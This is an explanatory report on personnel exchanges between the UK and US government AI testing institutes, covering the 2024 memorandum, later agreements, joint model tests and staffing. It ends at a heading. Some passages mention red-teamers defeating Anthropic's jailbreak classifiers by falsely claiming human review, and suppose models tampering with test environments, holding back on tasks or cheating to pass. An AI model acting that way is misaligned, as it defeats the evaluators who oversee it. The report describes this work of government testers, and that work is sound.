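# Staff Exchanges and Secondments Between the UK and US AI Safety Institutes

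## What are the two institutes, and what does lending staff involve?

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum agreeing, among other things, that the institutes would explore personnel exchanges. Since then the British institute has changed its name and its parent department once each, and the American one has changed its name twice.

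### The UK institute

Both institutes date from November 2023, when the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It counts similar bodies, many started with British help, in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

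The institute began as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also told it to test models from any source, open or closed, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The letter lists close partners in defence and intelligence, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. An American on loan to the institute might well sit near people who handle secret material, even if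 the loan did not involve that material.

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and scrapped the department within a week, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), states that responsibility for the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", which supports the prime minister and coordinates other government departments. Ball, relaying an account by Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, places the institute under a new unit at Number 10. The two descriptions are compatible because the government was also creating an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with core Cabinet Office functions.

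The institute's parent department is now the Cabinet Office. On 30 November 2026 the institute's directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on a page whose footer still places the institute within DSIT, but the footer is almost certainly out of date. The Cabinet Office was the lead publisher of an October announcement about the institute's work, and DCMS (2026), the culture department that took over much of DSIT's digital business, does not list the AI Security Institute on its September chart of senior management. Any British commitment to lend staff would therefore presumably need the Cabinet Office's agreement. Such reorganisations also slow ordinary paperwork. One consultant told Ball in July that no work would get done before September or October.

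### The US institute

The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute. The US government announced it at the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST, according to the wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

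The US institute's present name, CAISSI, follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the order, which covers every executive department and agency. Some agencies still write "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but NIST complied quickly. It last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the institute probably took this third name between those dates. AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but in the institute's name it means ordinary AI.

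The US centre's work has changed less than its name. In 2025 SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that the renamed centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. NIST now describes the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in nearly the same words on its web page. The centre writes guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour, and coordinates its methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments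 and the intelligence agencies.

Because those evaluations are unclassified, a British expert could in principle contribute to some of them without seeing American secrets. But NIST also gives the centre the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and a British official seems unlikely to work on that. A secondment would probably have to be limited to technical testing.

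### What testing before release means

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer gives outside testers access to a model that the public cannot yet use. The testers pick a danger and build tasks that would reveal it. For cyber-attacks, they might set up a vulnerable mock company network, tell the model to break in, and record how far it gets. For biological weapons, they might measure how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help than without it. Evaluators call that difference "uplift", and NIST has published a draft guide to measuring it, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Testers also try to get round the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. If they report early enough, the developer can fix what they find or hold the model back.

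All this depends on the developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill. The US institute works through its voluntary agreements. When one institute lends staff to the other, a company that has let one government's testers see an unreleased model may want a say before an official of the other government sees it too.

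The two institutes do similar enough work that a tester from one should find much of the other's work familiar. They carried out a joint pre-deployment test, listed by NIST, while both still had "Safety" in their names. In 2026 both examined GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June for anyone to download. The US institute published an assessment of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October the British government announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that its institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

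### Ways of moving a person between governments

People use "exchange" for anything from a two-day trip to a new job. The arrangements differ in who employs the person, who directs their daily work, and how much of the host's internal material they see. The table shows the usual terms for each, though individual agreements can differ.

| Arrangement | Who employs the person | Who directs the work | Access to the host's internal material |
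|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | Home organisation | Home organisation | What the host shows in meetings |
| Liaison posting | Home organisation | Home organisation | What the host chooses to share with the home government |
| Secondment | Home organisation | Host, day to day | What the task needs, within the host's rules |
| Detail (US term) | Home agency | Host, day to day | As for a secondment |
| Two-way exchange | Each person's own home organisation | Each person's host | As for a secondment, on both sides |
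| Guest researcher at NIST | Home organisation; the guest does not become a federal employee | NIST, within the terms of an agreement | What the agreement allows |
| Outright hire | Host | Host | As for other staff in the same post |

Suppose the US institute is testing a model that has started to tamper with its own test environment, and an engineer in London saw the same behaviour a month ago. On a visit, the engineer could spend a few days describing what the London team saw and what worked. A liaison officer posted to Washington could quickly pass questions and answers between the two teams. But a liaison officer represents the home agency and takes instructions from it, so the US institute could not assign that person part of the test to repair.

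On secondment, the engineer would join the team, take tasks from an American manager and use American systems, while the UK institute kept paying the salary. This is the most natural meaning of "lending an expert". If the US institute lent someone to the UK, US officials would probably call it a detail, the federal term for temporarily assigning an employee elsewhere without changing the employer. Guest researcher status lets outsiders work at NIST without joining the federal payroll, so a British secondee could have that status there. Hiring the engineer outright would give the US institute the firmest control, but the UK institute would lose the engineer permanently, and the US institute's citizenship rules might forbid the hire.

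Even within one government, staff can be employed by one body and directed by another. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). An informal arrangement may be enough for colleagues who share an employer, but two governments exchanging staff would need a written agreement on who directs them.

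A two-way exchange is two secondments under one arrangement, and they need not happen at the same time. An exchange implies that staff move in both directions, so it fits routine training better than a crisis, when the institute that needs help is unlikely to have anyone to send back.

### Why lend anyone in an emergency?

Few people in either government can test frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The AI Security Institute advertises over 100 technical staff, and the Associated Press calls its American counterpart "tiny". Neither government can quickly hire more, because people with these skills can usually earn more at an AI company. Both governments are also preparing for AI incidents. In its October announcement, the Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, could spread faster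 and wider than the emergencies governments plan for. It added that responding would take new expertise. NIST has published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems.

Much of what a tester knows can be shared without sending the tester abroad. Organisations outside government have adopted the UK institute's evaluation software, and a team in Washington can run the same code and ask staff in London questions by video call. Sharing a tool or a result this way is faster than sending a person.

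Lending staff helps with work that other forms of cooperation don't cover. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because the test has a fault, or because it is holding back, and the score can look the same each time. It may also pass by cheating, a problem the US institute has written about on its research blog. Telling these apart requires reading long records of what the model did and noticing what looks odd, a skill people mostly learn by working next to someone who has it. Some material also cannot leave the host's building or network, so an expert who has to see it must go there. Published work helps less than it once did, because by November 2026, according to the Associated Press, the US institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, though the two governments can still share findings privately.

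So a loan makes most sense when the host needs judgement rather than software, and when the problem will last long enough for a newcomer to be useful. A loan is at short notice if useful work starts between two days and four weeks after the request. In less than two days, one institute can realistically offer the other only a call or a shared file. Beyond four weeks, the loan starts to look like an ordinary posting, which the two sides can arrange at an ordinary pace. The period is measured to the start of useful work rather than to arrival, because an engineer who has landed in Washington may still be waiting for a building pass, a login and permission to see the model.

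## What did the 2024 memorandum say about staff?

The published account of the memorandum, the UK government's short online summary *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), has one line on staff: the institutes intend to "explore personnel exchanges". Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, and the British government published the summary the next day.

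### The commitments and their verbs

According to the summary, the two institutes intend to:

- develop a common approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
- perform at least one joint test, on a model that the public can already use
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety
- explore personnel exchanges
- share information about all their activities, as far as national law and contracts allow.

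The two governments also planned similar partnerships with other countries, and work with other governments on international standards for testing AI.

"Intend to" applies to the whole list, so none of it is strictly a promise. But an outsider could easily check whether the institutes had performed a joint test, and the summary gives a minimum number of tests and a type of model. It would be harder to check whether they had "explored" exchanges, which could mean one meeting at which officials agreed that exchanges were too difficult. The line on staff gives no number, deadline, seniority or length of posting. It does specify that people would move between the two institutes, so it would not cover lending a British tester to the US Department of Energy, for example.

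The joint test was probably easier to commit to than a staff exchange, because each team could work on a publicly available model from its own building. Sending an employee abroad raises questions about visas, vetting and pay, which two institutes less than six months old may not have worked out. They were also small. The British institute had just over 30 staff in London in May 2024, according to Carter's *UK AI Safety Institute to Expand to San Francisco*.

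Donelan reported the agreement to Parliament on 16 April in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The statement repeats the list almost word for word and keeps the cautious verb in "explore personnel exchanges".

### Stronger wording in the announcements

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* and the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) are nearly identical press releases. According to the headline points at the top of each, the institutes are to develop shared capabilities through "information-sharing, close cooperation, and expert personnel exchanges", which suggests that the governments had agreed to exchange staff. Further down, the institutes only intend to draw on each other's expertise "by exploring personnel exchanges".

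The UK AI Safety Institute went further than the summary on its own website, where *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to "enable expert talent transfers". "Enable" suggests removing obstacles, and a "transfer" could even be permanent, though nothing in the summary supports a permanent move. The same sentence also mentions sharing access to models, while the summary mentions only sharing information.

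Some journalists left out the hedge. The Independent reported that the two countries would "exchange information and personnel". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the institutes would share their know-how through secondments of researchers from both countries. It also cited Donelan's comment to the *Financial Times* that the partnership was modelled on the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, the British and American agencies that intercept communications. Donelan evidently hoped for a close relationship, but the comparison does not show that the two countries had agreed terms for lending staff.

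Raimondo, by contrast, did not mention staff in the speech prepared for the signing, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. She described the partnership as being about better evaluations, aligned guidelines and a future network of similar institutes. Where these accounts conflict, the summary and the statement to Parliament deserve the most weight because they list each commitment, while the headlines and the institute's web page condense them. On that evidence, the governments had agreed to explore exchanges but not yet to hold any.

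### What a non-binding memorandum does

A memorandum of understanding is an informal, non-binding record of an arrangement between states, according to the guide to treaties from the Inner Temple Library, a law library in London. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure calls the commitments in such documents "political not legal". The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that they may still carry "significant moral or political weight".

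Under the memorandum, officials at the institutes had ministers' approval to spend time on exchanges and could expect the other side to take a proposal seriously. A government that did nothing would risk some embarrassment but not a court case. The risk of embarrassment has probably fallen since the Biden administration and the Sunak government, which made the agreement, left office.

A memorandum of this kind does not make the practical arrangements a secondment needs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), which is public in full, is a good guide to what such texts usually contain. It lists exchanges of talent, including between the two countries' AI safety institutes, among the areas that cooperation "may include". Each government pays its own costs,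 and neither expects the other to spend anything extra. The memorandum does not authorise sharing classified information. The two sides also do not intend it to cover information about identifiable people, so even sending a candidate's employment record might require a separate written agreement.

The Australian and Canadian governments gave themselves 30 days to each name the officials responsible and 180 days to draw up a joint workplan. They can also add "implementing arrangements" for particular activities, and a staff exchange would almost certainly need one.

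The UK–US memorandum probably leaves similar gaps. Nothing in the summary creates a post for a visiting tester or a budget to pay for one. As a non-binding arrangement, the memorandum also could not change either country's law on immigration or security vetting. After the signing, a British engineer going to the US institute still needed the same visa and clearance as before, as well as permission under American rules to use American government systems.

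The limits on sharing information could also hinder a secondment. The summary makes sharing subject to contracts, which presumably include the institutes' agreements with developers. If a company showed a model to the UK institute on condition that only the institute's own staff see it, the memorandum would not entitle an American secondee at the institute to see it. The UK institute would need the company's permission or a contract that already allowed for secondees.

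### Was the full text ever published?

The British government appears to have published only a note that "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. The note's landing page on the UK government website has a single date, 2 April 2024, and no sign that anyone has since added a fuller version. The department that published the note had been more open two months earlier, when it published an agreement with Canada on sharing computing power. *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024) has the numbered paragraphs of a formal text.

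Publishing only a summary is not unusual in Britain. The Inner Temple Library notes that the UK does not publish its memorandums or register them with the United Nations, though departments evidently make exceptions. Malhotra (2026), a Foreign Office minister, explained in *Treaties*, a written answer to Parliament, that any department can negotiate a memorandum and that the Foreign Office keeps no central list. Malhotra added that departments may need to draw important ones to Parliament's attention, for example through a written statement. Donelan did this in April 2024.

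American law requires more openness, at least for some agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains the rules, which Congress extended to non-binding documents in 2022. The State Department must send Congress the text of every "qualifying" instrument and, with some exceptions, publish it. The department began applying the new rules in October 2023, six months before Raimondo and Donelan signed the memorandum.

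The AI memorandum would qualify if officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of the relevant House or Senate committee wrote to the Secretary of State about it. Under the State Department's regulation, officials are to consider factors such as the document's importance to relations with the other country and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. The memorandum could plausibly qualify because two cabinet members announced the partnership in person, but officials have a good deal of discretion. The law exempts documents that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, but this exemption would not obviously cover one signed by the commerce secretary.

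A full copy of the memorandum may be in the files that the State Department posts online in monthly bundles. Failing to find it there would not prove much, because the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described the information in the department's published records as "Delayed, Incomplete, or Difficult to Find".

An unpublished text could well contain clauses on costs, confidentiality or points of contact, as the Australian–Canadian one does. It is less likely to contain a firmer promise about staff, because both governments promoted exchanges at the top of their press releases and would have had good reason to quote any commitment that went beyond exploring them.

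### Staff clauses in later agreements

On 18 September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. It lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" as one way to advance their partnership, without the earlier word "exploring".

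The deal provides no firmer legal footing than before, since it creates no binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, so a trade dispute could delay cooperation on AI testing. The governments also wrote that the deal does not alter existing agreements between them, so it did not replace the 2024 memorandum, and anyone proposing a secondment could cite both.

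Britain's agreements with other countries vary more in their wording. The strongest wording came in May 2024, seven weeks after the American memorandum. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two countries said they "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) promised "a new secondments initiative", and Carter reported that the partnership would open secondment routes between the two countries.

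The firmest British language on secondments was in the Canadian document, where "will put measures in place" commits officials to act, which "explore" does not. But that document was a ministerial statement, and the two governments were still working towards a memorandum. Canada had also yet to announce the details of its institute, so it was not ready to send or receive staff.

The agreement with Australia two years later is harder to interpret because the two governments described it differently. The UK government's press release of 25 May 2026, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, said it would "open the door to staff exchanges". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), published the same day, lists sharing information, joint research and support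 for an international network of institutes, but does not mention staff. The Australian officials may have left out a minor clause, or the British press office may have interpreted a vague one generously. Australia is unlikely to have objected to staff exchanges, since its memorandum with Canada that March included exchanges of talent. But its institute, like Canada's in 2024, was still being set up.

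Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the earlier promise to put measures in place became a plan for "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement also promises "regular exchanges" of information on AI capabilities and risks. The two governments intend to share sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so they evidently do not regard the AI partnership as a sufficient basis for passing secrets.

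The change in the Canadian wording is the most informative detail in these later agreements. If the 2024 secondments initiative had become a regular programme, the governments would probably have said so when they renewed the partnership, rather than going back to exploring the idea. So 29 months of partnership had probably not produced a standing way to lend staff.

This is weaker evidence about individual secondments. One or two people could have spent a few months in the other country's institute without an announcement, and officials drafting the renewal could have used the familiar phrase anyway. The Canadian wording is even weaker evidence about the Americans, whose institute has different staff and rules. Establishing whether any British or American testers changed places would require evidence from outside these agreements.

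"Explore" may also reflect legal caution more than reluctance. Officials cannot sensibly promise to send a tester before they know whether the host's rules would let a foreign tester in. A vague clause does not stop two willing institutes from arranging a single secondment, provided they meet the legal and security requirements in both countries. In an emergency, officials could cite the memorandum to show that ministers had already endorsed the idea, though they would still have to negotiate the terms.

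## Did any exchanges take place?

There is no public evidence that either institute has lent a member of staff to the other. Neither government appears to have named a secondee or announced that a secondment had taken place between April 2024 and December 2026. One or two unannounced secondments are possible, because both governments publish little about where individual officials work. The institutes have cooperated in other ways, including at least three joint tests of AI models, but nothing published suggests that this work required anyone to move from one institute to the other.

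### What the official record shows

Three of the UK institute's reviews of its own work mention no staff exchange with the US institute. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published seven weeks after the signing, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described the memorandum as a commitment to work "interoperably" on testing, standards and research. The only secondments the report mentions are those planned with Canada. *Our First Year*, published that November by Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reports "several joint testing exercises" with the US government and shared work on classifying risks, but nothing about staff. A year later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) listed ten achievements, including exercises with national security partners and a research partnership with Google DeepMind, but no exchange with the Americans.

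A first posting to Washington would have been good material for any of these promotional articles, but a few months' work by one engineer might have seemed too minor to include.

Ministers have not reported an exchange either. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and its global partnerships. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister at DSIT, replied that the institute had agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts, among others, and shared information with security partners (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She did not mention staff exchanges, though they would have been relevant to both parts of the question.

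On the American side, NIST's list of recent AI news in early December 2026 also included no staff exchanges. It did include a joint test with the UK institute and agreements between the US institute and two American organisations.

The most detailed British figures on staff loans are in DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, which covers the institute's last full financial year in that department. On 31 March 2026 the core department had 76 staff on loan to other organisations, 28 of them short-term and 48 longer-term, and was hosting 186 people from elsewhere. The tables sort these people by grade but do not show where they went or came from. They would not distinguish an engineer on loan to Washington from a policy official on loan to the Treasury, which is a far more common kind of loan in the civil service. The figures also cover a single day, so they would miss a secondment that had ended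 before then.

Staff biographies add little evidence of exchanges. According to the UK government's *Interim Director*, Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and had advised on security and defence policy in "both Whitehall and Washington". The Washington work could have been anything from occasional meetings to a long posting, and the biography does not connect it with the US institute. The UK government's biography of Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, describes jobs in the institute, its predecessor and the Cabinet Office. UK AISI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford among its other leaders' former workplaces, but those leaders changed employers rather than going on secondment. A secondee would more likely be a mid-level tester, and governments rarely publish biographies of mid-level staff.

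### How the institutes divided the 2024 tests

Two tests in late 2024 give the clearest view of the two teams at work. The institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. In each case they had access for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before release.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describe the work as "separate but complementary tests". The institutes mostly covered the same subjects with different tasks.

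| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, of which 32 were private |
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions, with and without specialist software | Results not published |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving a machine-learning model | Private tasks in software engineering, reasoning and acting as an agent |
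| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Public and private jailbreaks |

This division needed little sharing of staff or sensitive material because each institute could finish its part without the other's systems. The US institute mainly used publicly available tests, while the UK institute ran its own private tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Claude exercise "parallel" testing, which is a better description than "joint".

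The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) has separate American and British chapters on methods and results, and each institute ran its own tests. They did work together on methodology and on interpreting the findings. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its answers, which could have led testers to conclude that the model lacked an ability it actually had. Staff therefore tried a small set of tasks, looked for problems, adjusted the prompts and test environments, and ran everything again. The institutes did not say whether they compared notes in person, but most of this collaboration could have been done by video call.

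The US institute gained some British expertise through software. For its cyber tests, it rebuilt a public set of challenges to use agents based on Inspect, the UK institute's free evaluation software.

The US institute needed extra people to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what o1 did during the cyber tasks, and got them from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These experts judged how realistic the tasks were and how the model's strengths might carry over to real attacks. For biology, NIST also lists help from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security. A tester on loan from the UK could have helped with the transcripts, but the US institute could find experienced people in its own government, presumably with far less paperwork.

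A secondee could still have taken part. According to NIST, staff from "both Institutes" did the testing, which could include a British engineer working temporarily in the American team. But the teams had evidently arranged the work so that it did not require a visitor.

### Cooperation since 2025

Much of the cooperation in 2025 took place through the AI companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Each institute worked under its own agreement with Anthropic. The government testers found that they could get a request past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it. They also built a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, which hid harmful exchanges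 so well that Anthropic redesigned the system.

Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions with them. It also gave them the filters' scores so they could see how close an attack had come to working. This was closer contact than a one-off test would require, but it was between a company and two governments. Some testers may have visited Anthropic's offices, but that would not have been a secondment to the other institute.

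OpenAI worked with both institutes in a similar way. CyberScoop reported that the institutes had studied ChatGPT's capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and that the work had expanded to attacking OpenAI's agents to find their weaknesses. In 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced partnerships with both governments. Again, a company can work with both institutes without either sending staff to the other.

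The two institutes worked together more closely in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a single set of results under both institutes' names. One test measured whether the model could turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Another measured how far it could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

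If testers from the two institutes ever worked side by side, this was a likely occasion, but NIST does not identify who ran each test, or where. The browser test is public, so either institute could have run it alone. NIST published the findings on 23 July, seven days after the model's release. This shows that the institutes can produce a joint result well within the four weeks that count here as short notice, at least for a limited set of cyber tests. A secondee already in place might have helped, but there was hardly time to arrange a new secondment after the release.

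The institutes also collaborate on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK institute coordinates. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that its members, then ten bodies similar to the UK institute, would meet for the first time the following week. Such meetings let testers get to know each other, which could make it easier to ask for help later. The delegates presumably kept working for their own institutes, so these were visits rather than staff exchanges.

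### The San Francisco office

The UK institute once planned to put its own staff in the United States. Donelan announced on 20 May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco that summer. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave its purposes as hiring more people, working closely with the US institute, and getting to know the wider AI research community. Carter reported that the institute would also use the office to share research and conduct joint evaluations. The office would also be close to several of the largest AI companies.

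The San Francisco office would not have been an exchange, because its staff would have worked for the British government under British managers. According to UKAuthority, the institute planned to recruit a technical team there under a research director, to complement the London headquarters. San Francisco is also across the country from NIST's headquarters in Maryland. The team could have visited American colleagues more easily than Londoners could, but would have had no more right to join an American test.

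There seems to be no official statement that the planned San Francisco office opened, closed or was cancelled. Hogarth wrote in May 2024 that the institute would advertise jobs there "soon". Six weeks later, the government that had announced the office lost a general election. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in their review that November, and neither did Beaumont at the end of 2025.

At least one of those reviews would probably have mentioned an active office with its own research director, so the plan may well have lapsed or shrunk. But a few staff could have worked from California without a formal opening. Job advertisements from late 2024, a lease or an entry in the department's property records would show how far the plan got.

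### Why is there so little on record?

One possibility is that exchanges happened and the governments kept them quiet. The UK institute kept its biology findings from both 2024 tests private, no doubt because such results can be dangerous. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Given this record, the institute may not volunteer the names of its secondees, especially if they do sensitive work.

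But both governments have publicised their plans for exchanges. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) highlighted the planned exchange of talent, and eight months later the British government promoted possible exchanges with Australia. Officials who publicise a plan usually have good reason to report its success. The US institute also named the National Security Agency as a source of experts, so it does not treat all borrowed staff as secret. Secrecy could plausibly explain why a name or a short posting went unreported, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of any reference to a regular programme over more than two and a half years.

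The institutes may not have needed to exchange staff. They completed the 2024 tests by dividing the work, and could share software and discuss results remotely. This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the successful cooperation and the lack of secondments.

But the institutes may have divided the work because they could not easily put their people in one team. If so, a shared team might have done better. The o1 report lists several ways to reach clearer conclusions, including more time and greater resources, but it does not mention a shortage of visiting staff. Because the tests were planned and covered models that had not yet caused any harm, they are also poor evidence of what either institute would need in an emergency, when the people who usually do the work might be overwhelmed.

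Citizenship and clearance rules could also have blocked an exchange that both institutes wanted. Officials would have known most of these rules by September 2025, when their governments again agreed to exchange talent, so they presumably did not consider them insurmountable. But the legal obstacles and a lack of need probably reinforced each other, because a manager who can get most of an expert's help on a call has little reason to spend months arranging a visa, a building pass and a contract.

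The politics of AI safety also changed in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Fortune (2025) observed that Peter Kyle struck a "very similar note" when he renamed the British institute that week. Plans made under the old name could easily have lost their sponsors. But this change cannot explain why there was no sign of an exchange in the previous ten months, when both governments still promoted AI safety. Cooperation also continued afterwards. The two governments renewed the idea of exchanges that September, and their institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

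More recent tension came too late to explain what happened during most of the period. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### What evidence would settle the question?

A freedom of information request would be the easiest way to find out. Someone could ask the Cabinet Office how many of the institute's staff have worked on loan to an American agency since April 2024, and how many American officials the institute has hosted. A similar request to NIST could cover NIST employees on temporary assignment to the UK institute and guest researcher agreements with the UK institute's staff. There do not appear to be any published replies to such requests. British departments often withhold exact figures below five to avoid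 identifying people, but even "fewer than five" would be informative if the department confirmed that the number was not zero.

Confirmation that no secondments took place would rule out secret ones but would not explain why there were none. The institutes' correspondence about the memorandum might. If testers never asked for a colleague from the other institute, they probably did not need one. If lawyers or security officials stopped a draft secondment agreement, the obstacle was legal. If officials approved a proposal and then dropped it in early 2025, that would suggest a political reason. Former staff could probably answer much of this in an interview, including whether anyone informally visited the other team for a few weeks.

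The Technology Prosperity Deal may eventually lead to an official account of any exchanges. Verdict reported that its terms include a working group of ministers within six months, and a formal review within 12 months of the deal taking effect and every year after. A thorough review should cover whether anyone has gone on an exchange, but the governments might not publish it, and any delay to the deal would also delay the first review. A parliamentary question could get an answer sooner, if it were about the number of secondees rather than the state of the partnership.

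## Can the institutes spare staff, and do their governments want it?

The UK institute could probably lend one or two testers for three months without much harm to its work, unless Britain faced an emergency of its own. The US institute is much smaller and has had unsettled leadership since July 2026, so it would struggle to lend or host staff. The British government says it wants close cooperation with Washington. The White House has been less consistent. In September 2026 it asked American companies to keep new models from the UK institute, then dropped the request within weeks.

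### Staff and money

DSIT reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure in May: roughly 100 employees in total. The official figure is probably more reliable, and it excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams. By either count, the institute has about tripled in size since May 2024.

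UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The New York Times reports a total of £360 million in government money, about five and a half years' worth at that rate. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on the period this money covers. Spread over three years, for example, it would raise annual funding by about 60%.

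The US institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the newspaper's exchange rate, nearly nine times as much. The gap in expertise is probably smaller, because the US institute can borrow people from other agencies, as it did from the National Security Agency in 2024.

The US institute does not appear to publish a headcount, but its budget gives a rough ceiling. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, a $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The institute could employ more only if staff cost less or another budget paid for some of them.

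### What a three-month loan would cost

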